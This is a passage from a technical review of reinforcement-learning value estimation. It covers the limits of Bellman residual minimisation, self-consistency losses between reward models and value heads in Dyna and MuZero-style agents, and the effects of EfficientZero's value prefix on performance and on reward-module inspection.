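These bounds assume that the residual is known wherever the policy goes. A finite dataset may not cover all of those states and actions, and then a small residual on the data doesn't guarantee accurate values. Suppose a state s₀ leads to s₁, all rewards are 0, and the data contain only the step out of s₀. If the value head outputs C for s₀ and C/γ for s₁, the residual on the data is zero for any C, even though the true values are 0. If it instead outputs 0 for s₀ and −C/γ for s₁, the value of s₀ is correct but its residual is C. Fujimoto and colleagues prove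 more generally that if the policy can get from the data to even one state-action pair missing from the data, infinitely many wrong value functions satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on the data.

Coverage also matters when the aim is a good policy rather than accurate values. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) compared policy search that minimises the residual with policy search that directly maximises the average value, and found that the residual was generally a bad substitute. According to the summary in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026), minimising the residual works well only if the training states are distributed like those the best policy would visit.

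### Low residuals and wrong values in simulated robots

Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether these problems occur in practice. They took trained policies for five simulated robots and learned the values of each policy from recorded data. They could calculate the residual exactly because the simulator and the policies are deterministic. One dataset for each robot came from the policy itself, and the others came from noisier versions of it. A noise level of 0.1 means that 10% of actions were completely random and the rest had a small random disturbance.

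They compared two methods on all these datasets. *Bellman residual minimisation* trains the critic to minimise the squared residual directly. *Fitted Q-evaluation* trains the critic towards r + γQ̂(s′, a′) but holds that target fixed during each update. The table gives the results for two of the robots, with the value error as a percentage of the average true value.

| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: mean squared residual | Value error | Fitted evaluation: mean squared residual | Value error |
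| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, same policy | 0.96 | 3% | 39 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 36% | 1,376 | 13% |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 50% | 144 | 25% |
| Humanoid, same policy | 1.11 | 6% | 46 | 2% |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 69% | 138 | 3% |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 63% | 484 | 10% |

On every noisy dataset, for all five robots, fitted evaluation had a larger residual but a smaller value error than residual minimisation. With residual minimisation on HalfCheetah, the residual at the highest noise level was a tenth of what it was on the policy's own data, while the value error was about 17 times as large. An engineer who went by the residual alone would have picked the worst value head in that column. Residual minimisation also tended to produce values closer to those of the noisy policy that gathered the data than to those of the policy under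 evaluation.

Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because residual minimisation still produced large value errors when Fujimoto and colleagues used a single complete episode of 1,000 steps from the policy itself. In this experiment, they also trained a value head on Monte Carlo targets. On HalfCheetah, residual minimisation had a mean absolute residual of 0.41 and a mean value error of 23.4, compared with 0.76 and 8.9 for fitted evaluation and 2.76 and 2.75 for Monte Carlo training. Residual minimisation's small errors mostly had the same sign, so they added up along the episode. Its value error was the largest on all five robots. On Ant and Humanoid, Monte Carlo training had both the smallest residual and the smallest value error.

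The residual is still a usable loss when the data come from the policy under evaluation, because the upper bound then applies to the states in the data, and reducing the residual also limits the value error. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value heads by minimising the residual and found a correlation between residual and value error of 0.74 to 0.99 on such data. When they measured both on slightly noisy data, the correlation was between −0.46 and −0.83, so a smaller residual tended to go with a larger value error.

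### Which side of the equation training changes

The squared residual contains the value head's output for both the current state and the next. Residual minimisation follows the full gradient and adjusts both values. Fitted evaluation differs only in putting a stop-gradient on the next value, so it adjusts just the current one.

Suppose V̂(s) = 0, the reward is 0, V̂(s′) = 10 and γ = 0.99. Fitted evaluation raises V̂(s) towards 9.9. The residual gradient also raises V̂(s), but it lowers V̂(s′) by almost as much. If s′ leads to a real reward of 10, its value was already correct, and later training on s′ has to undo the change. If the 10 comes from a foreign goal, lowering it happens to help, but the update is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on any reward received after s′.

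This explains part of the gap on noisy data. When the data contain no step out of s′, residual minimisation can set V̂(s′) to whatever makes the loss small. In fitted evaluation, V̂(s′) depends on how the network generalises from similar states, and Fujimoto and colleagues think this is why it gets better results. But generalisation can go wrong, and then fitted evaluation passes the error back to earlier states, as in the corridor.

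The full gradient's advantage is stability. When the target is treated as fixed, each update still changes the next target, and with off-policy data the values can grow without limit. *Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) proposed residual gradients, which avoid this by always descending on a single, unchanging loss. It also proposed mixing the two kinds of update. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) revived the mixture for neural networks. Adding it to an agent with slowly updated target networks didn't help in general, but after a change to how these networks were used, it clearly outperformed DDPG, a standard method for controlling simulated robots. The full gradient can therefore be useful in a working agent, even though a low residual is poor evidence of accurate values.

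### Why one next state is not enough

The simulated robots were deterministic. The residual is harder to calculate in a random environment because it includes an average over all possible next states, and a log usually records only one of them.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether state A leads to B, which always gives a reward of 10, or to C, which always gives 0. Without discounting, the true values are 5 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, and all residuals are zero. But if the loss is computed from the single next state logged at each step, every step out of A has an error of 5, because the value either rises from 5 to 10 or falls from 5 to 0. The steps out of B and C have no error, so the mean squared error is 12.5. If the value head instead outputs 7.5 for B and 2.5 for C, every step has an error of 2.5 and the mean squared error falls to 6.25. Minimizing this loss therefore favors a value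 of 7.5 for B, even though its reward is always 10.

The average squared one-sample error equals the squared residual plus the variance of r + γV̂(s′). Training can reduce the variance by making the values of possible next states more alike, even if their rewards differ. Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023) show in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* that more data doesn't help. Fixed targets avoid the problem during training because their variance doesn't depend on the value being adjusted, so the best fit is still the average target.

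An unbiased estimate of the squared residual's gradient requires two independent next states from the same starting state. This is called the *double-sampling problem*. In a deterministic environment, the second sample would be identical to the first, so one is enough. In a random environment, the agent needs a model that can produce a second sample, and *Toward Efficient Gradient-Based Value Estimation* (2023) notes that this is typically possible only in simulation. Zhu and Ying (2019), in *Borrowing From the Future*, instead make up for the missing sample with randomness from later steps of the same trajectory. They show that this stays close to unbiased training if the transition probabilities change slowly from one state to the next. In language-model training, *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) uses a residual over the whole trajectory, which needs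 only one generated answer per prompt.

Zitovsky and colleagues estimate the average by training a second network to predict r + γ max Q̂(s′, ·) from the current state and action. Regression with a squared loss converges on the average of its targets, so the noise cancels out. They estimate the residual as the difference between the critic and this second network on held-out data. This works only if the second network can represent the average well. Theoretical work often guarantees this by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that for every value function the network can represent, it can also represent the corresponding average target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) discusses this assumption.

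Their paper also argues directly against the view that Bellman errors are useless for choosing between value functions. On recorded data from four Atari games, they trained 100 critics per dataset and used several methods to pick the best five. On a scale where 0% means the worst possible five and 100% the best, their method scored from 65% to 95% depending on the game, while the uncorrected one-sample error scored from 47% to 87%. Computing the better estimate took almost a week per dataset on six high-end graphics processors.

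These results fit with those of Fujimoto and colleagues, because Zitovsky and colleagues state two conditions under which the residual is informative. First, some candidates must have very small residuals. In a test with only four states, among candidates with high residuals, the best had a return of 0.953, while the one with the smallest residual had a return of 0.185. Second, the data must cover every state-action pair. If each pair makes up at least a fraction ψ of the data, the value error is at most the residual divided by (1 − γ)√ψ, with both measured as root mean squares. With a million pairs, ψ can't exceed one in a million, so at γ = 0.99 this bound is at least 100,000 times the residual. Real errors are usually far smaller, but a bound this loose can't rule out a foreign goal.

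### When different states look the same

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto raised a more basic objection, which Fujimoto and colleagues also mention. If an agent can't tell some states apart, the Bellman error may be impossible to learn from any amount of data.

The argument compares two environments. In the first, state A always leads to B with a reward of 0. From B, the agent either stays in B with a reward of −1 or returns to A with a reward of 1, with equal probability. The second environment has two versions of B that look identical to the agent. A leads to either version with equal probability and a reward of 0. One version always returns to A with a reward of 1. The other leads to either version with equal probability and a reward of −1. Both environments produce the same sequences of observations and rewards with the same probabilities.

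If the value head outputs 0 everywhere, all residuals are zero in the first environment because the rewards from B average to zero. In the second, the two versions of B have residuals of −1 and 1, and the agent spends a third of its time in each, so the mean squared residual is 2/3. The agent can't tell from the data which of these numbers is correct. The values that minimise the mean squared residual also differ between the two environments, so the agent can't learn which values to aim for. The size of the value error may also be unknowable, but training on Monte Carlo targets still finds the values that minimise it.

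*A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later responded to this problem by defining an identifiable Bellman error, which depends only on what the agent can observe. In the example, this error averages over the two versions of B and is zero in both environments. The paper also studies approximations that project the error onto a simpler set of functions. These can reduce a large error in some states to zero. Training then does not correct the values in those states, so a foreign goal there would remain.

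For an agent with limited observations, minimizing value error may be the wrong aim. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026), in *Commit to the Bit*, study a corridor whose states look identical but have different values. The value error is smallest when the agent assigns the corridor the average of these values, but they argue that the agent should use the value of the state where it enters. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method with one-step targets, failed even in very short corridors. A version that repeats the same action until the observation changes found the best policy quickly.

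### What a residual penalty can and cannot detect

A residual penalty works best against an error that starts in a well-covered state. If the last state of the corridor appears often in the data, its residual of 10 stands out in a list of the largest residuals, and training on it removes the source of the errors in all the earlier states. The same list would show whether a reward edit has reached the value head. In the option B example, if the value head was correct before the engineer raised the later reward from 0.5 to 1.2, the residual computed with the module's output is now −0.7 in that state and still zero in the states that lead to it. Residuals computed with the old logged rewards would be zero everywhere and would not reveal the edit.

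The penalty is much weaker against small errors that all have the same sign. A residual of 0.01 in every state adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared loss, but at γ = 0.99 it produces a value error of 1. With complete episodes from the current policy, an engineer can find such errors by adding up the discounted one-step errors with their signs. The intermediate values cancel, leaving the initial value estimate minus the return. This is the same as the accuracy test and needs as much data as any other use of complete returns.

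The residual also can't reveal mistakes in the reward module. If the module wrongly outputs 10 for the last state of the corridor, a value of 10 there has a residual of zero. Calculating a state's residual also requires at least one step out of that state in the data. A learned model could supply imagined steps where the data have none, but the residual would then depend on the model's predictions for states where it had no data to learn from.

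## What happens when the reward model and the value head are trained to agree?

On an imagined step, the reward, the next state and both values in the Bellman equation are all predictions. If the two sides of the equation differ, any of these predictions could be wrong. The training method determines which of them change, and therefore whether the values end up following the reward module or the reverse.

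### Dyna changes only the values

Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes the simplest choice, a family of agents called Dyna. A Dyna agent mixes real steps with steps that it imagines using a learned model of the world. It updates the model only after real steps, to fit the reward and next state it observed. After every step, real or imagined, it moves the value of the starting state towards r + γV̂(s′).

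Sutton tested this in a 6-by-9 maze, with a reward of 1 at the goal and none elsewhere. Without imagined steps, each trip to the goal added only one step to the route the agent had learned. With 100 imagined steps for every real one, the learned route extended almost back to the start by the end of the second trip, and the agent generally took the shortest path by the fourth.

Dyna trains its model on observed rewards and uses the model to train its values, but it never uses the values to train the model. The reward module is the *anchor*, the part that stays fixed while training adjusts something else to fit it. Recent agents often keep this arrangement, including Dreamer 4 by Hafner and colleagues. In *MA-JEPA* (2026), a method for training teams of agents, the critic learns from predicted rewards, and a stop-gradient on the imagined states keeps the critic's loss from changing the world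 model.

### A forerunner that lets the model change too

*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) used agreement to train the model as well. Its network estimates a return by running an internal model forward for up to 16 steps. Stopping after k steps gives one estimate, made of k internal rewards and the value of the last internal state, so a single run produces many estimates of the same return. Ordinary training moves these estimates towards the observed return. A *consistency update* instead moves each estimate towards a weighted average of them all, with a stop-gradient on the average, and needs no observed return.

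Silver and colleagues tried 0, 1 and 9 consistency updates on unlabelled mazes for every update on a labelled one. For a given number of labelled mazes, more consistency updates always gave more accurate predictions.

An engineer would have little use for the internal rewards, though. Training ties only the totals to observed returns, and one internal step can represent many real ones, so a single internal reward has no fixed meaning. The consistency updates can also change these rewards.

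### Three losses with the same minimum

Farquhar and colleagues compared three forms of the self-consistency loss they add to the grounded losses. Below, s₀, s₁, … are the states of an imagined trajectory, and sg[ ] marks a stop-gradient.

Residual: Σ ( r̂ₖ + γV̂(sₖ₊₁) − V̂(sₖ) )²

Direct: Σ ( sg[ r̂ₖ + γV̂(sₖ₊₁) ] − V̂(sₖ) )²

Reverse: Σ ( r̂ₖ + γV̂(sₖ₊₁) − sg[ V̂(sₖ) ] )²

For any given set of predictions, the three losses have the same size. They differ only in what their gradients can change:

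- The residual loss can change the reward module, both values and the transition model, which is the part that predicts the next state.
- The direct loss can change V̂(sₖ). From k = 1 onwards, the transition model produced sₖ, so the loss can change the transition model as well. It never updates the reward module. Dyna minimises this same loss but updates only the value head.
- The reverse loss can change the reward module, the transition model and the next value, V̂(sₖ₊₁), but holds V̂(sₖ) fixed.

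In the last state of the corridor, the reward module correctly outputs 0 and the value head wrongly outputs 10. Suppose the episode ends after this state, so the next value is 0. The table shows the values these two outputs would reach under each loss alone, assuming that a loss that can change both makes updates of equal size to each.

| Loss | Reward at the end | Value at the end | Remaining disagreement |
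| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyna or direct | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reverse | 10 | 10 | 0 |

All three outcomes are perfectly consistent, but only the first is right. The reverse loss has trained the reward module to output the reward implied by the wrong values. An engineer who inspected the module would find a reward of 10 in that state and might conclude that the agent was working as designed. The direction of the gradient determines which part is trained to match the other, and measuring agreement after training can't reveal that direction.

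The grounded loss limits this damage where there is data. Suppose both losses are squared, with a weight of 1 on matching the observed reward of 0 and a weight of 0.25 on agreeing with a value that stays at 10. The reward module would then settle at 2. (Farquhar and colleagues used these weights in their larger experiments, but with a different kind of loss.) In states that the data doesn't cover, nothing would stop the reward module from reaching 10.

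The reward model and value head can also agree trivially, for example with zero reward and zero value everywhere or, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 and a value of 100 everywhere. The residual loss can lead to such solutions by changing the rewards and values together. The direct loss can't change the rewards, which Farquhar and colleagues expected to be an advantage because reward modules usually learn well from observed rewards alone.

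Training with the direct loss can still bypass the reward module in two ways. First, if an imagined state's value is too high, training can change the transition model to predict a different state whose value already fits, instead of lowering the value. Second, in a MuZero-style network, the dynamics function outputs both the reward and the next state, so changing one can shift the other through their shared layers. The grounded losses then have to undo these changes.

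### How the three losses performed

Farquhar and colleagues first ran each method 30 times on random problems with 20 states and 4 actions, small enough to store every reward, value and transition probability in a table. They then added the losses to Muesli, a relative of MuZero that computes its training targets by looking one step ahead instead of running a tree search. They trained it five times on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and five times on each of five Atari games.

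| Method | Learning the values of a fixed policy in small problems | Learning to play the six games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dyna | Faster than without imagined steps | Consistently worse than plain Muesli |
| Residual | No benefit | Poor |
| Direct | Fastest | Better than plain Muesli in all but one game |
| Reverse | Harmful | Better in several games, but less reliably |

The reverse loss probably did harm in the small problems because the values start out random, so early in training it fits the model to noise. The differences were smaller when the agent also had to improve its policy. The direct loss still performed best there, but the residual and reverse losses were competitive.

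The residual loss did even worse with neural networks than in the tabular experiments. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model drifted towards trivial solutions, which a deep network has more freedom to find, at the expense of the grounded losses.

The direct loss helped modestly in larger tests. It raised the median score across 57 Atari games, with four runs per game. In five runs on 9×9 Go, it also made the agent stronger against the program Pachi, with or without tree search in the test games.

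Imagining trajectories with the logged actions worked considerably worse than sampling new actions from the policy, so much of the benefit came from action sequences that aren't in the log. Trajectories longer than the five steps used in grounded training made performance worse. One imagined trajectory per real state was usually enough, and adding more helped little. The experiments in the paper took about 50,000 device-hours on Google's TPU chips, and preliminary work took about as much again.

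These gains don't show that the values had become more faithful to the reward module, because scores can also improve when the model's transitions adapt to the values. In one variant, the direct loss updated only the model, and this did about as well as updating both the model and the value head. In another experiment, the agent didn't use the model or its predictions to choose actions or compute value targets. The self-consistency loss still helped, apparently by improving the features that the parts of the network share.

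### When the reward module starts out wrong

A reward module can keep learned values grounded only to the extent that it is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues returned to the small problems and started the reward module at the true rewards plus random noise. Each method accumulated more value error over training as they added more noise, but the direct loss deteriorated faster than Dyna. The gap was widest when the transition model learned from observed transitions rather than from values.

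The reward module received the same grounded updates in both cases, so it recovered equally fast. In Dyna, the reward module's early errors could damage only the values. The direct loss updates the agent jointly, which lets both information and errors reach more of its parts. The early errors therefore also spread from the values into the transition model, whose own errors then damaged the values further.

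When Farquhar and colleagues added the noise to the initial values instead, the direct loss's advantage seemed to grow slightly with the noise, but the confidence intervals overlapped. They warn that some bad starting values could reinforce themselves.

### Why Dyna failed with MuZero-style models

Dyna's poor results with Muesli were unexpected because similar training had worked on Atari with models that learn to predict observations. Instead of predicting observations, a MuZero-style model only has to produce internal states from which the network can predict rewards, values and policies along the logged actions.

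*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such models work on other action sequences. The researchers trained MuZero on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the sum of predicted rewards along a sequence of actions with the actual total. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew as the sequences got longer, even within the 5 or 10 steps that training covered and even for the agent's own policy. It was larger for sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose.

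In a further test, He and colleagues removed the value head from the search and scored plans by predicted rewards alone, continuing each plan with random actions. When they also removed the policy network's guidance, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The guidance kept the search closer to familiar actions, for which the model was more accurate.

A reward module can thus be accurate on real states and still give the wrong total for an imagined trajectory, because the internal states it receives have drifted from those it learned on. Dyna trains the values on these totals and does not correct the drift, while the direct loss also adjusts the transition model. This may be why Dyna hurt Muesli and the direct loss helped it, although He and colleagues did not test either method.

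### When a perfect fit gives the wrong values

MuZero's own value loss also compares a value on an imagined trajectory with a target, but it takes the rewards in that target from the log, which rules out the trivial solutions. The loss still doesn't guarantee correct values if the model is *stochastic*, meaning that it samples the next state at random.

Voelcker and colleagues analysed the loss as a *surrogate*, a loss that stands in for the one the designer wants to minimise. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the intended loss. They proved that MuZero's value loss is uncalibrated when the model is stochastic, even if the model is perfect.

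The earlier coin toss, which leads from state A to B (worth 10) or C (worth 0), illustrates the problem. A perfect stochastic model also predicts B and C with equal probability, but it samples independently of the real toss. Whether the model samples B or C, the logged game went to B in only half of the cases, so the target is 10 half the time and 0 the other half.

With the correct values of 10 for B and 0 for C, the prediction misses the target by 10 in half of all cases, so the average squared error is 50. A value head that fits this loss perfectly outputs 5 for both states, which makes the error always 5 and lowers the average squared error to 25, the minimum possible. The agent would then accept a sure 7 to leave B and lose 3. More data or a larger network would only bring the values closer to 5, and an engineer watching the loss would think training was succeeding.

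MuZero also applies its value loss to real observations before any imagined step, which reduces the bias. If that part of the loss had equal weight in the example, the values would settle at 7.5 and 2.5.

Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) point out in *λ-models* that a stop-gradient doesn't help here. The target is already fixed, and the problem is that the prediction and the target belong to two different random outcomes.

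The original MuZero and most of its successors avoid this bias because their models are deterministic. Such a model predicts a single internal state after A, and the best value for that state is 5, the correct average. The 2023 paper attributed the bias to random environments in general, but in 2025 Voelcker and colleagues classified the loss as calibrated for deterministic models even in random environments. They also proved that, under some continuity conditions, a deterministic model can predict the average next value exactly.

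This makes one of the earlier experiments harder to interpret. Voelcker and colleagues added noise to the actions of a simulated running humanoid. At the highest noise level, an agent with MuZero's loss did no better than one whose model was trained without regard to values, while an agent that trained its values on predicted rewards performed better. The agents followed a design with a deterministic model, so the bias in the coin-toss example may not explain the drop in the MuZero-loss agent's performance.

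### Correcting the loss

Comparing single samples can distort a stochastic model as well as the values. Suppose the coin now gives B 60% of the time and C 40%, and the value head correctly outputs 10 for B and 0 for C. Training compares the value of the state the model sampled with the value of the state that really followed. With a correct model, these two values differ in 48% of cases, for an average squared error of 48. A model that always predicts B has an error of 40. Training therefore favours the second model, which raises the expected value after A from 6 to 10. A planner would then overrate A even though the reward module and the value head were both right.

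The excess error comes from the variance of the values under the model's own samples. This resembles the double-sampling problem, except that the second sample can come from the model. Voelcker and colleagues therefore draw at least two samples, average their values, estimate the variance of that average, and subtract it from the loss. In the example, the corrected loss is lowest when the model predicts B 60% of the time.

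The correction ensures only that the values are right on average over the predicted states. With the even coin, values of 5 and 5 satisfy it as well as 10 and 0. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss for the model and training the value head separately with an ordinary bootstrapped loss, which compares each state's value with what followed that same state.

They tested the losses on 1,000 random problems with 50 states each, using the true reward function so that reward errors could not affect the results. The correction did not help in nearly deterministic problems. In the other problems, combining the corrected model loss with separate value training reliably gave the smallest value errors. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did badly even in deterministic problems because the models started out highly random.

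The effect on behaviour was less uniform. Voelcker and colleagues trained agents on seven tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, using up to four model samples per prediction. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks but made little difference on the dog tasks. The improvement was smaller when the loss trained only the model, which suggests that errors in the value head had hurt performance more than errors in the model.

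Training values on the model's own predictions avoids the mismatch between two random outcomes, but it makes the values depend on how accurate the predicted rewards are. In their 2023 experiments, Voelcker and colleagues found that shrinking the model hurt the performance of an agent trained this way more than that of an agent trained with MuZero's loss. They attribute the difference to the real rewards in MuZero's targets, which kept the values accurate when the reward predictions were not.

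## What does EfficientZero gain by predicting sums of rewards?

MuZero's planner adds up the predicted rewards along an imagined path, and this total tends to become less accurate as the path gets longer. EfficientZero's reward module predicts the total directly.

### Why the timing of a reward is hard to predict

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with the video game Pong. The player on the right has stopped moving and is about to miss the ball. Anyone who sees the first image and knows that the player will stay still can tell that the player will lose the point, but it is much harder to tell at exactly which step the −1 will arrive. MuZero's reward module has to predict the exact step, because training compares each predicted reward with the logged reward for the same step. The model also builds each imagined state from the one before, so errors accumulate. After a few steps, one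 imagined state may fit several real situations, some just before the lost point and some just after it. Ye and colleagues call this the state aliasing problem.

Predicted rewards can add up to the correct total even when their timing is uncertain. Suppose the player is equally likely to lose the point at the third, fourth or fifth step. An ideal reward module would output the average reward for each of these steps, −1/3, and the three outputs would sum to −1, the correct total.

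With little data, though, a network may memorise when the point was lost in particular games and output a full −1 or 0 at each step. If it independently output −1 with probability 1/3 at each of the three steps, its predicted total would be right only 44% of the time. It would miss the lost point 30% of the time and count it two or three times in the other 26%. The true total after five steps is always −1, so it is much easier to learn.

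### How the network predicts a running total

The *value prefix* after k steps is the discounted sum of the first k rewards:

Pₖ = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ

The planner's score for a path is then

score = P̂ₖ + γᵏV̂(sₖ)

where P̂ₖ is a single output of the network, not a sum of k outputs.

EfficientZero predicts the prefix with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. At each imagined step, the network R reads the new internal state and its memory of the path so far. It then outputs the prefix up to that step and an updated memory:

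P̂ₖ, hₖ = R(ŝₖ, hₖ₋₁)

The memory h holds 512 numbers, all initially zero. It lets the network keep the total at −1 after counting the lost point, even if later states are ambiguous.

Training runs the model for five steps and compares the predicted prefix at every step with the running total of the logged rewards. Without discounting, rewards of 0, 0, −1, 0, 0 give the targets 0, 0, −1, −1, −1. A network that predicts the −1 reward one step late misses only the third target. With individual rewards as targets, the same mistake would cause errors at both the third and fourth steps. According to Ye and colleagues, a target at every step lets the LSTM train well even on limited data.

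A search can look further ahead than the five steps the LSTM trains on, so EfficientZero resets the LSTM's memory after every five imagined steps and starts a new running total. The score of an eight-step path combines one total for the first five steps with another for the last three.

### How much each component contributed

EfficientZero also added a latent consistency loss and an off-policy correction to MuZero. The correction uses fewer rewards from old games in the value targets and runs a new search to estimate the rest.

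In 2021, Ye and colleagues tested EfficientZero on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits an agent to 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play. They normalised the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is a human player who has also had two hours of practice. They then removed one component at a time.

| Version | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |
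| Without value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| Without latent consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| Without off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |

The consistency loss mattered most, but removing the value prefix also halved the median score. Without the prefix, scores fell in 20 games, rose in five and stayed the same in one. Three games (Demon Attack, Asterix and Road Runner) account for more than 60% of the drop in the mean.

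In Ye and colleagues' experiments, removing the prefix did more harm in Qbert than in Pong. The Qbert score fell from 13,782 to 6,360, a loss of 0.56 on the normalised scale, while the Pong score fell from 20.1 to 16.8, a loss of 0.09. Yet they suggest that the prefix matters more in games with sparse rewards, such as Pong, than in games with frequent rewards, such as Qbert.

In a more direct test, Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of Pong with a half-trained agent, trained both kinds of reward predictor on one part of the recording and tested them on the rest. The per-step predictor had the lower error on the training data, but the prefix predictor had a much lower error on the held-out data after five imagined steps. One would expect this if the per-step module had memorised the timing of rewards. However, the prefix method changes both the target and the network, which gains a memory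 of the path, so the test doesn't show which change helped.

The benefit also seems to depend on how much data the agent has. Ye and colleagues found that, with more data, the prefix helped early in training but less later, and off-policy correction was unnecessary. The consistency loss still made training much faster.

They also tested how the consistency loss affects predicted states. They froze the trained networks and trained a decoder to reconstruct the game image from the internal state. The decoder worked on the current state with or without the consistency loss, but it could recover the basic image from predicted states only if the agent had trained with the loss. The consistency loss therefore addresses the cause of the reward module's difficulty by giving the module more accurate states. It can do this just as well for a module that predicts one reward per step.

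### What later systems kept

In *LightZero*, Niu, Pu and colleagues (2023) compared MuZero plus the consistency loss with a version of EfficientZero that has both the consistency loss and the prefix, so the two agents differed only in how they predicted rewards. They left out off-policy correction because it was slow and had limited benefits. They trained each agent five times on each of six Atari games, and the prefix improved results only in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, removing the prefix had slightly raised the Ms. Pacman score, so the effect on a single game doesn't seem very reliable.

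The prefix did much worse in a grid world where the agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. MuZero with the consistency loss came close to the best possible result, while EfficientZero made no significant progress. Niu and colleagues suggest that the prefix may be harder to predict than the reward in such an environment. This is further evidence that predicting sums does not generally help when rewards are sparse.

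Later designs have mostly kept the consistency loss, but not always the prefix. *Spending Thinking Time Wisely* (2022), which speeds up tree search, uses all three EfficientZero components on Atari. On 9×9 Go, where the only reward comes at the end of the game and data are plentiful, it uses just the consistency loss.

*UniZero* (2024) went back to predicting one reward per step and adding up the predictions during the search. Its reward module still has a memory, because a transformer reads the earlier internal states and actions (the last four steps in Atari games). A reward module can therefore use earlier steps without predicting a sum.

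The same paper also reports a weakness in the consistency loss. MuZero agents normally see the last four frames of an Atari game. When given only one frame of Pong at a time, MuZero with the consistency loss failed to learn the game within 500,000 steps. A single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving, and the loss pulls each predicted state towards the encoding of such a frame, so information from earlier frames can get lost.

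It is less clear whether EfficientZero's direct successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), kept the value prefix. V2 reached a mean score of 2.428 and a median of 1.286 on Atari 100k. The paper describes a reward module that predicts one reward per step and doesn't mention the value prefix. But it describes the original EfficientZero in the same way, so the omission doesn't prove that V2 dropped it.

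In tasks where the agent receives a short list of measurements instead of images, the reward module's outputs range from −2 to 2. One step can earn up to 2 and five steps up to 10, so the module must be predicting single-step rewards. For images, Wang and colleagues mostly follow the original architecture, possibly including the prefix. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) builds on EfficientZero V2 and specifies a reward model that depends only on the current state.

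### How far the prefix ties a plan to rewards

The prefix ties the first k steps of a plan to observed rewards, but it doesn't constrain the value estimate that follows, because its loss compares predicted totals with logged totals and doesn't involve the value head's output. So even a perfect prefix would not stop the planner from choosing option B in the earlier example.

The prefix influences the learned values indirectly. Off-policy correction takes part of each value target from a new search, whose scores include predicted prefixes. More accurate prefixes should therefore improve the targets, although the targets still rely on bootstrapping.

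### Reading and editing a module that predicts sums

With MuZero, an engineer can feed the reward module one internal state and one action and read off the reward. EfficientZero's module takes a path as its input, and the reward for a single step has to come from the difference between two outputs:

r̂ₖ = (P̂ₖ − P̂ₖ₋₁) / γᵏ⁻¹

The table shows a hypothetical path at γ = 0.9 with a single reward of 1 at the third step.

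| Step | True reward | True prefix | Predicted prefix | Recovered reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

The five-step total is off by only 0.01, so the planner has an accurate estimate for the whole path. But an engineer who reads the recovered rewards would conclude that the third and fourth steps each earn about half a point. If the fourth step is a harmless action that follows the rewarded one, the module appears to reward the wrong action.

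The reward recovered by subtraction can also depend on the agent's earlier steps. A per-step module that reads only the current state and action always gives the same reward for the same inputs. The prefix network's memory of earlier steps affects both of the outputs being subtracted, and those effects may not cancel. An Atari game can have 18 actions, so more than 100,000 different four-action sequences could come before the fifth step, and an engineer could check only a small fraction of them.

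An engineer can see what reward the module predicts for the first step of a plan by encoding a real observation, imagining a single action and reading P̂₁. This works because the prefix after one step is just the reward for that step, and the memory is still empty at that point. The module may assign the same action a different reward when it comes later in a path.

Editing a reward is harder still. Suppose the predicted prefixes match the true ones in the table, and the engineer wants to remove the reward at the third step. Setting only the third output to 0 gives prefixes of 0, 0, 0, 0.81 and 0.81. This removes the recovered reward at the third step but creates one of 0.81/0.729, or about 1.11, at the fourth. The five-step total hasn't changed, so a planner that looks five steps ahead would give the path the same score.

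A correct edit must lower the third output and every later one by 0.81. If the same reward came at the first step of a path, all five outputs would have to fall by 1. In a per-step module, the engineer would only need to change the reward for that state and action, and the planner's sums would change by the right amounts.

Relabelling the logged rewards and retraining avoids these calculations, but the network may not apply the change consistently to paths that aren't in the log.

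A per-step reward module with the consistency loss is therefore the better starting point for a designer who wants a module that people can inspect and correct. In Niu and colleagues' Atari tests, it did about as well as the prefix in four of the six games. The case for the prefix is stronger when data are very limited and the agent's score matters more than a readable reward module.

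## How are out-of-date values recomputed during training?

EfficientZero uses search to choose moves and also searches again from positions in old games, replacing the old value estimates with the results. This is one form of *re-grounding*, which means recomputing value targets during training from rewards and the current policy. Agents that learn from little data depend on re-grounding because they train on the same games many times while their policy keeps changing.

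### Why stored targets go stale

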